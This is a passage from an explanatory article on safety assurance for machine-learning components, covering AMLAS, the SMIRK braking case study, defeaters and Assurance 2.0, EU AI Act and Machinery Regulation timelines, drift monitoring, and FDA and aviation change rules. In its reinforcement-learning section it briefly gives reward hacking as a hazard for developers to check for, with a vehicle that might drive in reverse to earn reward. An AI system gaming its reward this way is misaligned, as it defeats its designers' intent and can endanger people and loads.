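    - Goal G2: The definition of "person" covers everyone who may enter, in every posture.
      - Solution Sn1: Safety engineers' review of a year of recordings from the gate.
    - Goal G3: The model meets the limit on entries its developers have never used.
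      - Solution Sn2: A test with 3,000 entries and no misses.
    - Goal G4: The installed detector gives the same answers as the tested one.
      - Solution Sn3: A repeat of the test on the cell's own computer.

If the factory issues reflective jackets next spring, A1 will be false, and the test report, though still accurate, will no longer support G1. G1 is also far weaker than SIL 3 requires, so this tree could only be one branch of a larger argument in which something else, such as a laser scanner, protects the people the detector misses.

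For conventional software, a standard supplies much of the safety argument. Developers who use the techniques it lists for SIL 3 rarely have to explain why those techniques are enough. ISO/PAS 8800 can't offer this for AI in cars, because ISO considers the technology too varied and fast-changing for detailed requirements that would guarantee a low residual risk. For example, no committee could decide that 50,000 images are enough for a pedestrian detector, because the number depends on the model, the streets and the other sensors. Each project therefore has to make its own argument. Two companies with similar detectors may present very different arguments, and the assessor has to work through each from the beginning.

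### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) makes these arguments more uniform. Its creators include Hawkins and Habli, who also helped formulate the 4+1 principles. Each stage comes with a GSN template with blanks for the project's details. The table lists, for each stage, what developers must produce and a problem that would defeat the resulting argument.

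| Stage | What developers produce | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component; the component's safety requirements | A hazard that nobody identified |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements on performance and robustness, checked by experts or in simulation | A model that meets the metric but violates the original safety requirement |
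| 3. Data | Justified data requirements; separate data for development, internal testing and verification | A kind of person or scene missing from all the data |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions, internal test results | A design choice without a valid reason, such as reusing a model from a very different vehicle |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that had no part in development; formal proofs where possible | Developers who saw the verification data, or a proof of the wrong property |
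| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, integration tests, a plan for monitoring | Hardware or surroundings that differ from the assumptions |

In stage 3, the data must be relevant, accurate, complete and balanced. For the robot cell, relevant images come from a similar camera at a similar height, and accurate ones have correct labels. A complete set includes kneeling workers at dusk, and a balanced one has enough of them for the network to learn from. Verification data may be unbalanced on purpose, overrepresenting difficult scenes such as the fog in the stop-sign case.

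Stage 6 matters because the computer in a product is often less powerful than the one used for training, so engineers may have to store the weights with fewer digits. Suppose a worker's score is 0.503 and the threshold is 0.5. If the rounded weights change the score to 0.499, the installed detector misses a worker whom the tested one found. The developers therefore have to repeat the verification on the final hardware.

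Deployment can also send developers back to the earliest stage. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer diagnosis tool whose developers applied AMLAS. Use of the tool showed that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included this error, so the developers had to revisit the analysis.

AMLAS specifies which documents to produce but not how good their contents must be. Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements, justify the criteria for data, and check that the evidence stays valid in use. AMLAS also covers only the learned component, so developers have to combine it with a method for the whole system, such as ISO 21448. AMLAS is mainly used for models trained on labelled data before release, not for language models.

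### Components that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and learns which actions earn the most. There is no fixed set of labelled examples, because the program's own actions determine what it encounters next. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes *AMLAS-RL*, a version of the method that replaces the three data sets of stage 3 with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The four data criteria then apply to the situations these plans generate. If training takes place in a simulator, for instance, accuracy means that the simulated vehicle moves like the real one.

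The requirements also have to cover whole journeys, because a tester can mark one answer from a person detector as right or wrong, but one steering command is hard to judge without knowing what follows. Developers must record the reward function and look for "reward hacking", in which the program earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. For example, a delivery vehicle rewarded only for getting closer to its goal might learn to drive there in reverse, which could endanger its load.

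Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Independent test, 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
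| Independent test, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both general tests but not the targeted one, so the verification team advised going back to stage 3. The example shows why verification should include difficult cases, but the two passes are weaker evidence than they look. With 1,000 missions, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true success rate from about 57% to 63%. An average of 15.9 steps also doesn't show that the vehicle stays within 20 steps on each mission, because about half the missions could take 2 steps and the rest 30.

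The paper also contains an example of how a proof could establish the wrong property. The verification team built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle and wrote the requirements as formulas for a checking program. State 2 means a collision and state 3 means that the vehicle has reached its goal, but the formulas swap them. As printed, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The published results suggest that the team ran the correct check, so this is probably a misprint. But a checking program would also have accepted the wrong formula, which is why developers using AMLAS are asked to justify that each formal property represents what they intended.

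### SMIRK: a complete public example

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They released the software, the data and all 34 AMLAS documents, and warned against ever using SMIRK in a real car.

SMIRK works on an empty country road, in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres per hour and with at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network examines the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the object resembles the training data by compressing the picture and rebuilding it. The detector rebuilds familiar objects well, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt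 picture suggests an unfamiliar object. In that case, the car doesn't brake.

This extra check is needed because SMIRK has two hazards. It can miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. It can also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking, and the driver can do nothing about that.

The simulator had eight human figures, and the team divided them among the data sets so that each appeared in only one. The network was trained on a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes and a businessman. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model used a businesswoman, a boy and a construction worker for verification. Cylinders, cones, cubes and similar shapes represented everything other than pedestrians. The results on the verification data follow.

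| Requirement | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Finds pedestrians within 80 m in at least 93% of images | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses pedestrians within 50 m in at most 7% of images | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Gives false detections within 80 m in at most 0.1% of images | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Misses a pedestrian at least twice in at most 1% of five-image sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

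The anomaly detector brought false detections below the limit, but it increased the number of images in which SMIRK missed a nearby pedestrian from 165 to 2,927. SMIRK also doesn't meet its last requirement as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets them all. The requirement is that 99% of sequences be free of repeated misses, which allows 1% to fail, and 2.3% failed. This result passes in the test report only because the report uses a limit of 3%.

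The misses are also very unevenly distributed. The anomaly detector raised the number of missed images from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker, but only from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman. The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses, probably because his clothes look unlike those in the training data. The log of known errors includes partly hidden people, distant children and objects closer than 10 metres, but not him, even though people in work clothes are among those most likely to be standing on a country road.

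The percentages understate how serious these errors are, because once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for good. If the pedestrian network misses someone in one image, it can still detect them in the next, a tenth of a second later. If the anomaly detector rejected pedestrians in the first image as often as it did in all images within 50 metres, the car would never brake for about one pedestrian in 30. As in the stop-sign case, a system can meet a per-image requirement and still fail for a whole approach.

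The tests of the complete system did not show this problem. In 25 scenarios with pedestrians, four of them with the construction worker, SMIRK started to brake immediately every time. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. This still counted as a pass, because the requirement is only that SMIRK starts braking. The team repeated all 25 scenarios with small random changes and had no failures. But even if these 50 runs had been a random sample of real encounters, the 3/n rule would only put the failure rate below 6%.

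Borg and colleagues acknowledge many other gaps. The simulator contains only what somebody adds to it, so the network's data lacked the dustbins, animals and shadows that fill real images. All pedestrians had the same radar signature. The network failed to detect people at the edge of the image in 22% of cases. The limit of 93% came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from an acceptable accident rate. Because the industrial partners were worried about liability, the project removed most of the records of who had contributed what, which makes it harder for an outsider to judge how independent each contribution was.

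SMIRK is an early example and was never meant to meet the standard for a product. Its greatest value is that outsiders can find errors in it, such as the 3% limit, which they can't do with a confidential safety case. Imrie and colleagues describe a 2024 safety case for a learned component of a small physical vehicle, the Quanser QCar, which draws on AMLAS and SMIRK. It applies only three of the six AMLAS stages, and the developers had already built the component when work on the safety case began. Paterson and colleagues report a full application of AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, and also its use on a program that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis patients. The hardest part of the sepsis project was agreeing on what counts as unsafe treatment, which required clinicians, programmers and safety engineers to work together.

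### Assurance uncertainty

Even a safety case without mistakes leaves some assurance uncertainty, the doubt about whether the argument is complete and valid. Burton and Herd sort such doubts into four levels, which for the robot cell could look like this:

| Level | Source of doubt | In the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance | The number of misses varies from month to month |
| 2 | Limited data | 3,000 entries without a miss support the limit with 95% confidence |
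| 3 | Incomplete or irrelevant evidence | Nobody knows whether those entries resemble next year's |
| 4 | Missing knowledge of how things are connected | Nobody knows what makes a person hard to detect |

Testing another 30,000 entries in the same factory and season would greatly reduce the doubt at level 2 but hardly reduce it at levels 3 and 4. Developers can therefore collect more precise figures without making the whole argument much stronger.

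Burton and Herd look for weaknesses in a safety case by examining its context, evidence and reasoning separately. For SMIRK's anomaly detector, the context includes the assumption that engineers can define what counts as unfamiliar. The evidence is that the detector rejected cubes and pyramids, which is a poor guide to how it will respond to a dog. The reasoning is that a car is safer if it ignores unfamiliar objects, but the construction worker is a counterexample.

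They suggest several ways to reduce the doubt. Developers can narrow the conditions of use, or simplify the task so that the car must detect every obstacle, human or not. They can also investigate what causes the errors. If experiments showed that the anomaly detector reacts to the worker's jacket, the team would know which images to add and which test to repeat, which they couldn't learn from a high error count alone.

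Developers repeat this cycle of analysis, new data and training until the evidence is sufficient. A longer cycle begins after release, when experience in use can confirm or contradict the assumptions. If a new condition causes failures, the operator may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until the developers have revised the argument. Paterson and colleagues describe how Denney and Pai have applied this to aircraft that taxi by themselves. Measurements during operation show whether the argument still holds, and the design specifies in advance how the aircraft should recover if it doesn't.

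### Arguments that confirm what their authors believe

The people who write a safety case usually want to sell or use the system, and they start from the conclusion that it is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this invites confirmation bias, in which people notice evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. She argued that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

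The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is an example of a safety case that failed. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The independent adviser had supported it without checking it properly.

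SMIRK's 3% limit may be a slip, but it shows how such errors can go unnoticed. It made a failed test look like a pass, so nobody on the project had an obvious reason to recheck it.

Confidence in the whole argument is also hard to measure. Suppose a safety case depends on 20 claims, and the engineers are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It could be as high as 95% if all the doubts come from one shared assumption, or zero if each doubt concerns a different circumstance. The engineers would therefore need to know how the claims depend on each other. The 95% is also itself a judgement, an objection Burton and Herd make to all the numerical methods they discuss. In a 2017 review, Graydon and Holloway showed that proposed methods for calculating confidence can give implausible results.

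One remedy is to make doubts part of the argument. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false, a piece of evidence unreliable or a step in the reasoning invalid. For the argument tree of the robot cell, the defeaters could include these:

- A worker carrying a large box may not look like a person to the detector. (This attacks the claim G1.)
- The people who checked the 3,000 recordings may have overlooked a half-hidden worker. (This attacks the evidence Sn2.)
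- The 3,000 entries may come from only 40 workers, so they may not support a claim about visitors. (This attacks the step from Sn2 to G1.)

The engineers then have to refute each defeater with evidence, change the system or the claim, or openly accept the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby have built this into a method called Assurance 2.0, under which an argument is good enough when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to use the system.

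Assurance 2.0 also takes into account how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. A detector that misses one person in 10,000 has a 74% chance of passing the test with 3,000 entries, while one that misses one in 1,000 has only a 5% chance. A pass is useful evidence because it is about 15 times as likely with the better detector. High accuracy on the training images is almost equally likely with either detector, so it is very weak evidence.

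This method would probably have helped with SMIRK. Someone told to find reasons why SMIRK fails its requirements would compare each limit with the one in the test report and look for the group of pedestrians with the most misses. But a team can fill a document with weak defeaters that it knows how to refute, so how well the method works depends on who looks for defeaters.

The examples here give some support to this case for independent assessment. In the SMIRK project, reviewers who inspected the specification before testing added two missing requirements, that the system must detect pedestrians of any size and of any appearance. The independent team in the reinforcement-learning example found a weakness that the developers' own tests had missed. But SMIRK's independent verification reported that the system met every requirement, including the one with the wrong limit. Three of the paper's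 authors, from the two organisations that had developed the model, decided whether some of the final system tests had passed. The Nimrod's adviser was nominally independent but still failed to find the errors.

No controlled study seems to compare systems approved with and without defeaters or Assurance 2.0, so the evidence for these methods consists mainly of plausible reasons and individual cases. A regulator could get better evidence fairly cheaply by planting known errors in a few safety cases, such as a limit changed from 1% to 3%, and giving the cases to two groups of assessors, with only one group asked to search for defeaters. Comparing the share of planted errors that each group found would show whether the search is worth the effort.

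## Legal approval, and changes after approval

Even with a convincing safety case, a manufacturer can sell the robot cell in the European Union only if the cell meets product safety law. Customers may also ask for a certificate. A cell can meet a standard, hold a certificate, comply with the law or be safe without the other three being true.

| Statement | What makes it true | What may still be wrong |
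|---|---|---|
| "We followed the standard" | The developers did what the document requires | The document may set no limit on missed people |
| "We hold a certificate" | An assessor checked a particular product or process against a particular document | The certificate may cover another part or an older version |
| "The law presumes that we conform" | The product meets a standard that the EU has cited for certain legal requirements | The product may violate requirements that the standard doesn't cover |
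| "The cell is safe" | No intolerable risk remains | People may disagree about which risks are tolerable |

For example, the detector's developers may have a flawless quality management system and a certificate for it, but the certificate covers how the company works, and the detector can still miss one person in 1,000. Conversely, a light curtain may make a cell safe long before anyone certifies it.

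### A certificate for an encryption circuit

In May 2026 the chip design company Synopsys announced the first product certification for ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI in road vehicles. According to Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026), SGS TÜV Saar assessed the product, Synopsys's MACsec IP. The product is a circuit design, not a learned model, and it encrypts messages between a car's sensors, processors and control units.

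The certificate still has some value, because a circuit with predictable timing can be part of a car's safety argument. If encryption delays a camera image by a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers another three metres before the pedestrian detector receives the image. But the certificate is not evidence that any detector recognises pedestrians, though a buyer who reads only the headline might think it is.

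Embedded Computing Design also describes PAS 8800 as focusing on verified product behaviour. But each project builds its own argument under PAS 8800, so two certificates can rest on very different evidence. Synopsys supplies the assurance argument and the assessment report with the design. Buyers should check these documents to see which version and hazards the assessor examined, and what assumptions the assessment rests on. The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with EU law, because the EU has not cited PAS 8800 for that purpose.

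### When AI counts as a safety component

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its most demanding rules for "high-risk" systems. They include requirements on risk management, training data, logs, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*, AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product that certain EU laws regulate, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must need a conformity assessment by a third party, usually a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

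The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarified the term "safety component". A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control normally doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

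Manufacturers can't avoid the EU's rules on high-risk AI by describing a product as an efficiency tool. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives an example from the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, in which an AI optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The AI is a safety component because its failure could cause a fire, an explosion or the release of carbon monoxide. The draft also classifies systems that time lift doors or keep cars in their lanes as safety components.

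In the robot cell, the person detector qualifies by its purpose. It is less clear whether the optimiser that sets the arm's speed qualifies. Its purpose is to increase production, and its failure is dangerous only if the conventional speed limiter isn't working. The definition doesn't specify whether to take the limiter into account. The manufacturer can reasonably rely on the limiter if it can show that the optimiser can't disable the limiter.

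Under TR 5469, the usage level falls from A1 to A2 if the detector only sounds an alarm and an operator stops the arm. But human involvement has no effect on legal high-risk status under the draft guidelines, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports. The guidelines also treat the AI Act's definition of a safety component as independent of the definitions in other product laws, so a manufacturer has to determine separately under each law whether a part is a safety component.

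Parliament and Council also postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for a list of sensitive uses, including safety components of critical infrastructure such as the water supply, apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. The rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

### Machinery gets its own AI rules

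A vision system that detects people near a machine would have come under both the AI Act and the EU's new Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains how the Omnibus removed most of this overlap. The AI Act still determines whether the system is high-risk, but its technical requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament and the Council have empowered it to write.

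These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on the system itself, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use the AI Act's to obtain a presumption of conformity.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that machinery will have no equivalent binding rules on matters such as training data until August 2028. It describes a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of the cause.

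The Omnibus created the gap by postponing the rules, not by moving machinery out of the AI Act. It also postponed the AI Act's rules for other regulated products to August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait just as long under the Act. Workers lost a year of protection because of the postponement. They could lose more because of the move if the Commission finishes the delegated acts late or makes them weaker than the rules they replace.

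Machinery may also lose a check on whether its assessors understand the type of AI involved. Under the AI Act, notified bodies have to apply for approval by type of AI, with separate codes for images, text and systems that learn from their environment. A body qualified to assess programs that process text isn't automatically qualified to assess a camera detector. Machinery is no longer within this scheme, and the delegated acts aren't required to reflect it. The Machinery Regulation has its own rules for notified bodies, so the effect will depend largely on how strictly member states check those bodies' knowledge of AI.

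### What "self-evolving" means

The Machinery Regulation requires a third-party assessment for six categories of product. According to the European Parliament's summary, these include vehicle lifts and also safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A machine that contains such a system needs the assessment for that system. The law firm Gowling WLG explains in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) that the machine must stay within defined safety limits however its behaviour evolves.

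It is unclear whether a detector with frozen weights counts as "self-evolving". Gowling WLG reads the rule as covering every machine that uses machine learning for a safety function. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that a model with frozen weights may be covered if training has made it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it benefits from a broad interpretation.

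A good safety argument supports the broad interpretation, because freezing a network's weights doesn't make it easier to understand. But this interpretation makes the word "self-evolving" almost redundant, since nearly every learned model responds to inputs it has never seen. Intertek (2025) itself notes that most models in use have fixed parameters and only a few keep learning. If legislators had meant all of them, they could have written "machine learning". The narrow interpretation fits the wording better, but a manufacturer who relies on it takes a legal risk until the Commission or a court settles the question.

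A safety component is high-risk under the AI Act only if it needs a third-party assessment. So if a frozen model doesn't count as self-evolving, and no other rule requires the assessment, the AI requirements planned for 2028 won't apply to it either.

They will probably apply to the robot cell's detector. The Machinery Regulation has a second list of products that need third-party assessment only if the manufacturer hasn't fully applied harmonised standards, and this list includes protective devices that detect people. No harmonised standard under the regulation deals with AI yet, so the manufacturer of a learned detector would find it hard to avoid using a notified body. Future standards might let the manufacturer do the assessment itself, but under the draft guidelines the detector would still be high-risk.

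### One harmonised standard so far

In the EU, a harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies develop at the European Commission's request to support a law. CEN and CENELEC, the bodies responsible for the AI standards, publish the text. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks whether the text accurately reflects the law. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

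*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the effect as a shift in the burden of evidence. A manufacturer that follows a cited standard doesn't have to defend its own method in detail. It still has to comply with the law, and an authority that finds a dangerous fault can still act. An annex to each standard lists the legal provisions that its clauses support, and the presumption covers only those provisions.

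As of October 2026, the AI Act had one such standard. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated overview, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. It gives the next deadline as August 2025, which was also missed, while a presentation from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

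The standard that is ready, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard mainly supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. It can help the detector's developers show that they have proper procedures for testing and handling changes, but it doesn't limit how many people the detector may miss.

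Other standards were still drafts in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for public comment in May. The cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, is forecast for publication in January 2027. The first part of the trustworthiness standard, *prEN 18229-1*, deals with logging and is forecast for 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, the logging standard would take effect around the end of August 2027, about three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

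The total number of standards is a misleading measure of progress. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 in development, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

To save time, the standards bodies have let some drafts skip the formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. When a draft skips the vote, comments from the enquiry go into the next version, so the draft could become a standard with a known weakness. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are developed.

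### Who sets the threshold

Even a complete set of general AI standards would probably not contain a limit for the robot cell's detector. Bisconti and Galisai argue that such standards can't set meaningful performance thresholds for every sector. A miss rate that is acceptable in moderating online comments could be disastrous in medical diagnosis. The harm also depends on the rest of the system, including the people who operate it.

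They reply that general standards should define test methods, documents and the form of the evidence, while sector standards add the thresholds. For example, a general standard might specify how to measure a detector's behaviour in poor light. A machinery standard would set the lighting conditions to test and the number of misses to allow, while a railway standard could use the same test with different limits. Laboratories could reuse their equipment and knowledge, and manufacturers in different sectors would at least measure the same thing.

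This answers the claim that general AI standards are useless well, but the sector standards may not be able to set a single limit either. Two robot cells in the same sector could have the same tolerable rate of one dangerous failure in ten million hours. If people enter the first cell twice an hour, a detector with no backup can miss at most one person in 20 million. If someone enters the second cell once a day, the limit is about one in 417,000, which is 48 times higher. Adding a laser scanner as a backup would change the limit in either cell.

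A sector standard can still specify the tolerable risk and the method for calculating a detector's limit from it, but the calculation has to use the hazard analysis of the individual machine. TS 22440 could supply part of this method for functional safety, but its requirements are still unpublished. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and sector laws together. Such standards would support the division that Bisconti and Galisai propose.

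### Frozen, retrained and still learning

An approval applies to a product as it was when it was assessed. If the detector's weights are frozen, the copy in the factory is the same as the one the assessor saw, apart from differences in hardware. But Ullrich and colleagues point out that even limited retraining for a new task, known as fine-tuning, invalidates earlier proofs about the model. After retraining, the assessor can reuse the description of the cell and perhaps the test plan, but the developers have to repeat the tests. A detector retrained every month would never complete the two-month test with 3,000 entries.

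A component that learns in operation can change between one entry and the next. Suppose the detector uses its own answers as labels. It gives a kneeling worker a score of 0.3, below the threshold, so it saves the image as "empty" and trains on it. This lowers its score for similar images and makes it more likely to miss the next kneeling worker. An assessor can't approve such a component's behaviour in advance and can approve only its learning procedure and the limits around it, such as a conventional function that the component can't override.

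Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and they were part of the original assessment. The EU Machinery Regulation also defines substantial modification, and Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that those who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. A factory that retrains a detector on its own images could therefore take on duties it thought belonged to the supplier.

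The AI Act also has a grace period for older products. If a lift company lawfully sells one unit with a learned door controller before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling units of the same type and model after that date without meeting the high-risk rules. According to the Omnibus, the grace period ends when the company significantly changes the design.

The rule gives companies certainty, but it can discourage improvements. Suppose the old controller closes the doors on ten passengers a year, and a retrained version would close them on only four. If retraining is a significant change, the company has to pay for a full assessment before it can sell the better version, but it can keep selling the worse one without a new assessment. The law doesn't specify how much retraining is significant. A sensible regulator would look at whether safety-relevant behaviour has changed, because changing only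 the threshold can have a large effect, even though tiny changes to every weight may have none.

### Detecting drift

A frozen detector can miss more people after its surroundings change, as in the evening shift described earlier. That is an example of data drift, in which the model receives different inputs. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes. For example, if the factory decides that the arm must also stop for a hand reaching over the fence, images of such a hand, which were correctly classified as "empty" before, now require a stop.

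The miss rate can also rise when familiar inputs arrive in different proportions. Suppose the detector misses one person in 2,000 in good light and one in 200 in poor light. When it was approved, 10% of entries were in poor light, so it missed 0.9/2,000 + 0.1/200 = 0.00095 of all people, just within a limit of one in 1,000. If the share of entries in poor light rises to 16%, the miss rate rises to 0.00122, which exceeds the limit. A monitor that checks each image separately may not detect the change, because dark images were part of the training data.

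A simple statistical test can detect the change. The cell saves one image every half hour, or 336 a week, and counts the dark ones. If the share is still 10%, the expected count is 33.6, with a standard deviation of √(336 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 5.5. In one week, the cell counts 54 dark images, 3.7 standard deviations above that. Chance alone would produce such a high count less than once in 1,000 weeks.

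The engineers could set an alarm for any week with more than 50 dark images, about three standard deviations above the expected number. It would go off needlessly about once in ten years. If the true share rose to 16%, the alarm would have about a 70% chance of going off in the first week. If the share rose only to 12%, the miss rate would already be slightly above the limit, but the alarm would have only about a 5% chance of going off each week, so the drift could go unnoticed for months.

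Adding more tests increases the number of false alarms. If the engineers monitor 20 independent properties of the images in this way, they should expect about two a year. The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but dark images come in groups because it stays dark for hours. A real test would compare whole days or the same hours in different weeks, and would need more data to reach the same confidence.

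The drift test's biggest weakness is that it only detects changes in what it measures. Counting dark images won't reveal that workers have new jackets. Monitoring the detector's scores might not reveal it either, because an overlooked worker can get the same score as an empty cell. People therefore still have to check a random sample of recordings for missed workers. They can use the drift test to decide when to check more.

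The manufacturer also needs to decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm. Bisconti and Galisai recommend written rules on which changes can be monitored continuously, which require periodic tests and which require a formal reassessment. For the dark images, the factory could first install better lamps. This would restore the original test conditions, so the detector would not need retraining.

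### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers to get certain future changes approved together with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. A change that follows an authorised plan doesn't need a new submission. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans in December 2022. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

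A plan has three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the release of the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change may affect another. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use.

For example, the plan for a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for new types of scanner. The retrained version would still have to find at least 92% of strokes in a separate set of scans and not get worse for any age group. If it finds only 91%, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan. If the FDA has authorised the program only for adults, the manufacturer needs a new submission to extend its use to children.

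This approach suits devices whose inputs change often as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients. Without such a plan, a manufacturer might delay a useful correction to avoid the cost of another submission. But the plan is only as reliable as its tests, and two weaknesses are easy to overlook.

Repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass. Suppose each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, independent of the others. If the manufacturer trains and tests 20 such versions, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test data for the version the manufacturer chooses.

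The other weakness is that small losses can add up if each new version is compared only with the last. If each update is allowed to lower the share of strokes the software finds by one percentage point, ten updates could reduce it from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original, and with a fixed minimum, prevents this.

A plan for the robot cell could start with a much simpler change, such as lowering the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 without changing its weights. The detector would still find everyone it found before in the same images, so the change can only add stops. An assessor could approve it in advance with little evidence about detection, but should still set a limit on needless stops. A retrained detector could miss people it previously found, so the plan would have to require a complete new test after retraining.

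### Fixed models in aviation

Aviation authorities have begun with models that don't learn in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers AI that assists people or works with them, and assumes that developers train the model and freeze it before it enters service. The paper is non-binding guidance for early projects.

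EASA took the first step towards formal rules in November 2025, when it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components under the EU's aviation law, but aviation keeps its own authorities and approval procedures.

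SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a matching industry standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The first edition is for models that learn from labelled data before release and stay fixed in operation. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. Once authorities accept it, developers could use it for the learned component alongside the existing standards for aircraft software and hardware.

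If the model is frozen, an airline knows that every aircraft with the same software has the same detector, and investigators can reproduce the detector's answer after an accident. Developers can still retrain the model on the ground, but they must treat the new version as a design change. European aviation law already divides design changes into minor and major ones, with more scrutiny for major changes, so a retrained model doesn't necessarily need the approval process for a whole new aircraft.

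Requiring separate approval for changes can delay corrections. Suppose an airport installs a new type of runway light that a landing system fails to recognise. Under a change plan like those used for medical devices, the manufacturer might retrain and release the system within weeks, while a separate approval could take months. In the meantime, the airline can stop using the system at that airport, and pilots can land without it. A hospital, by contrast, may have no equally good substitute for a program that checks scans at night when no specialist is available.

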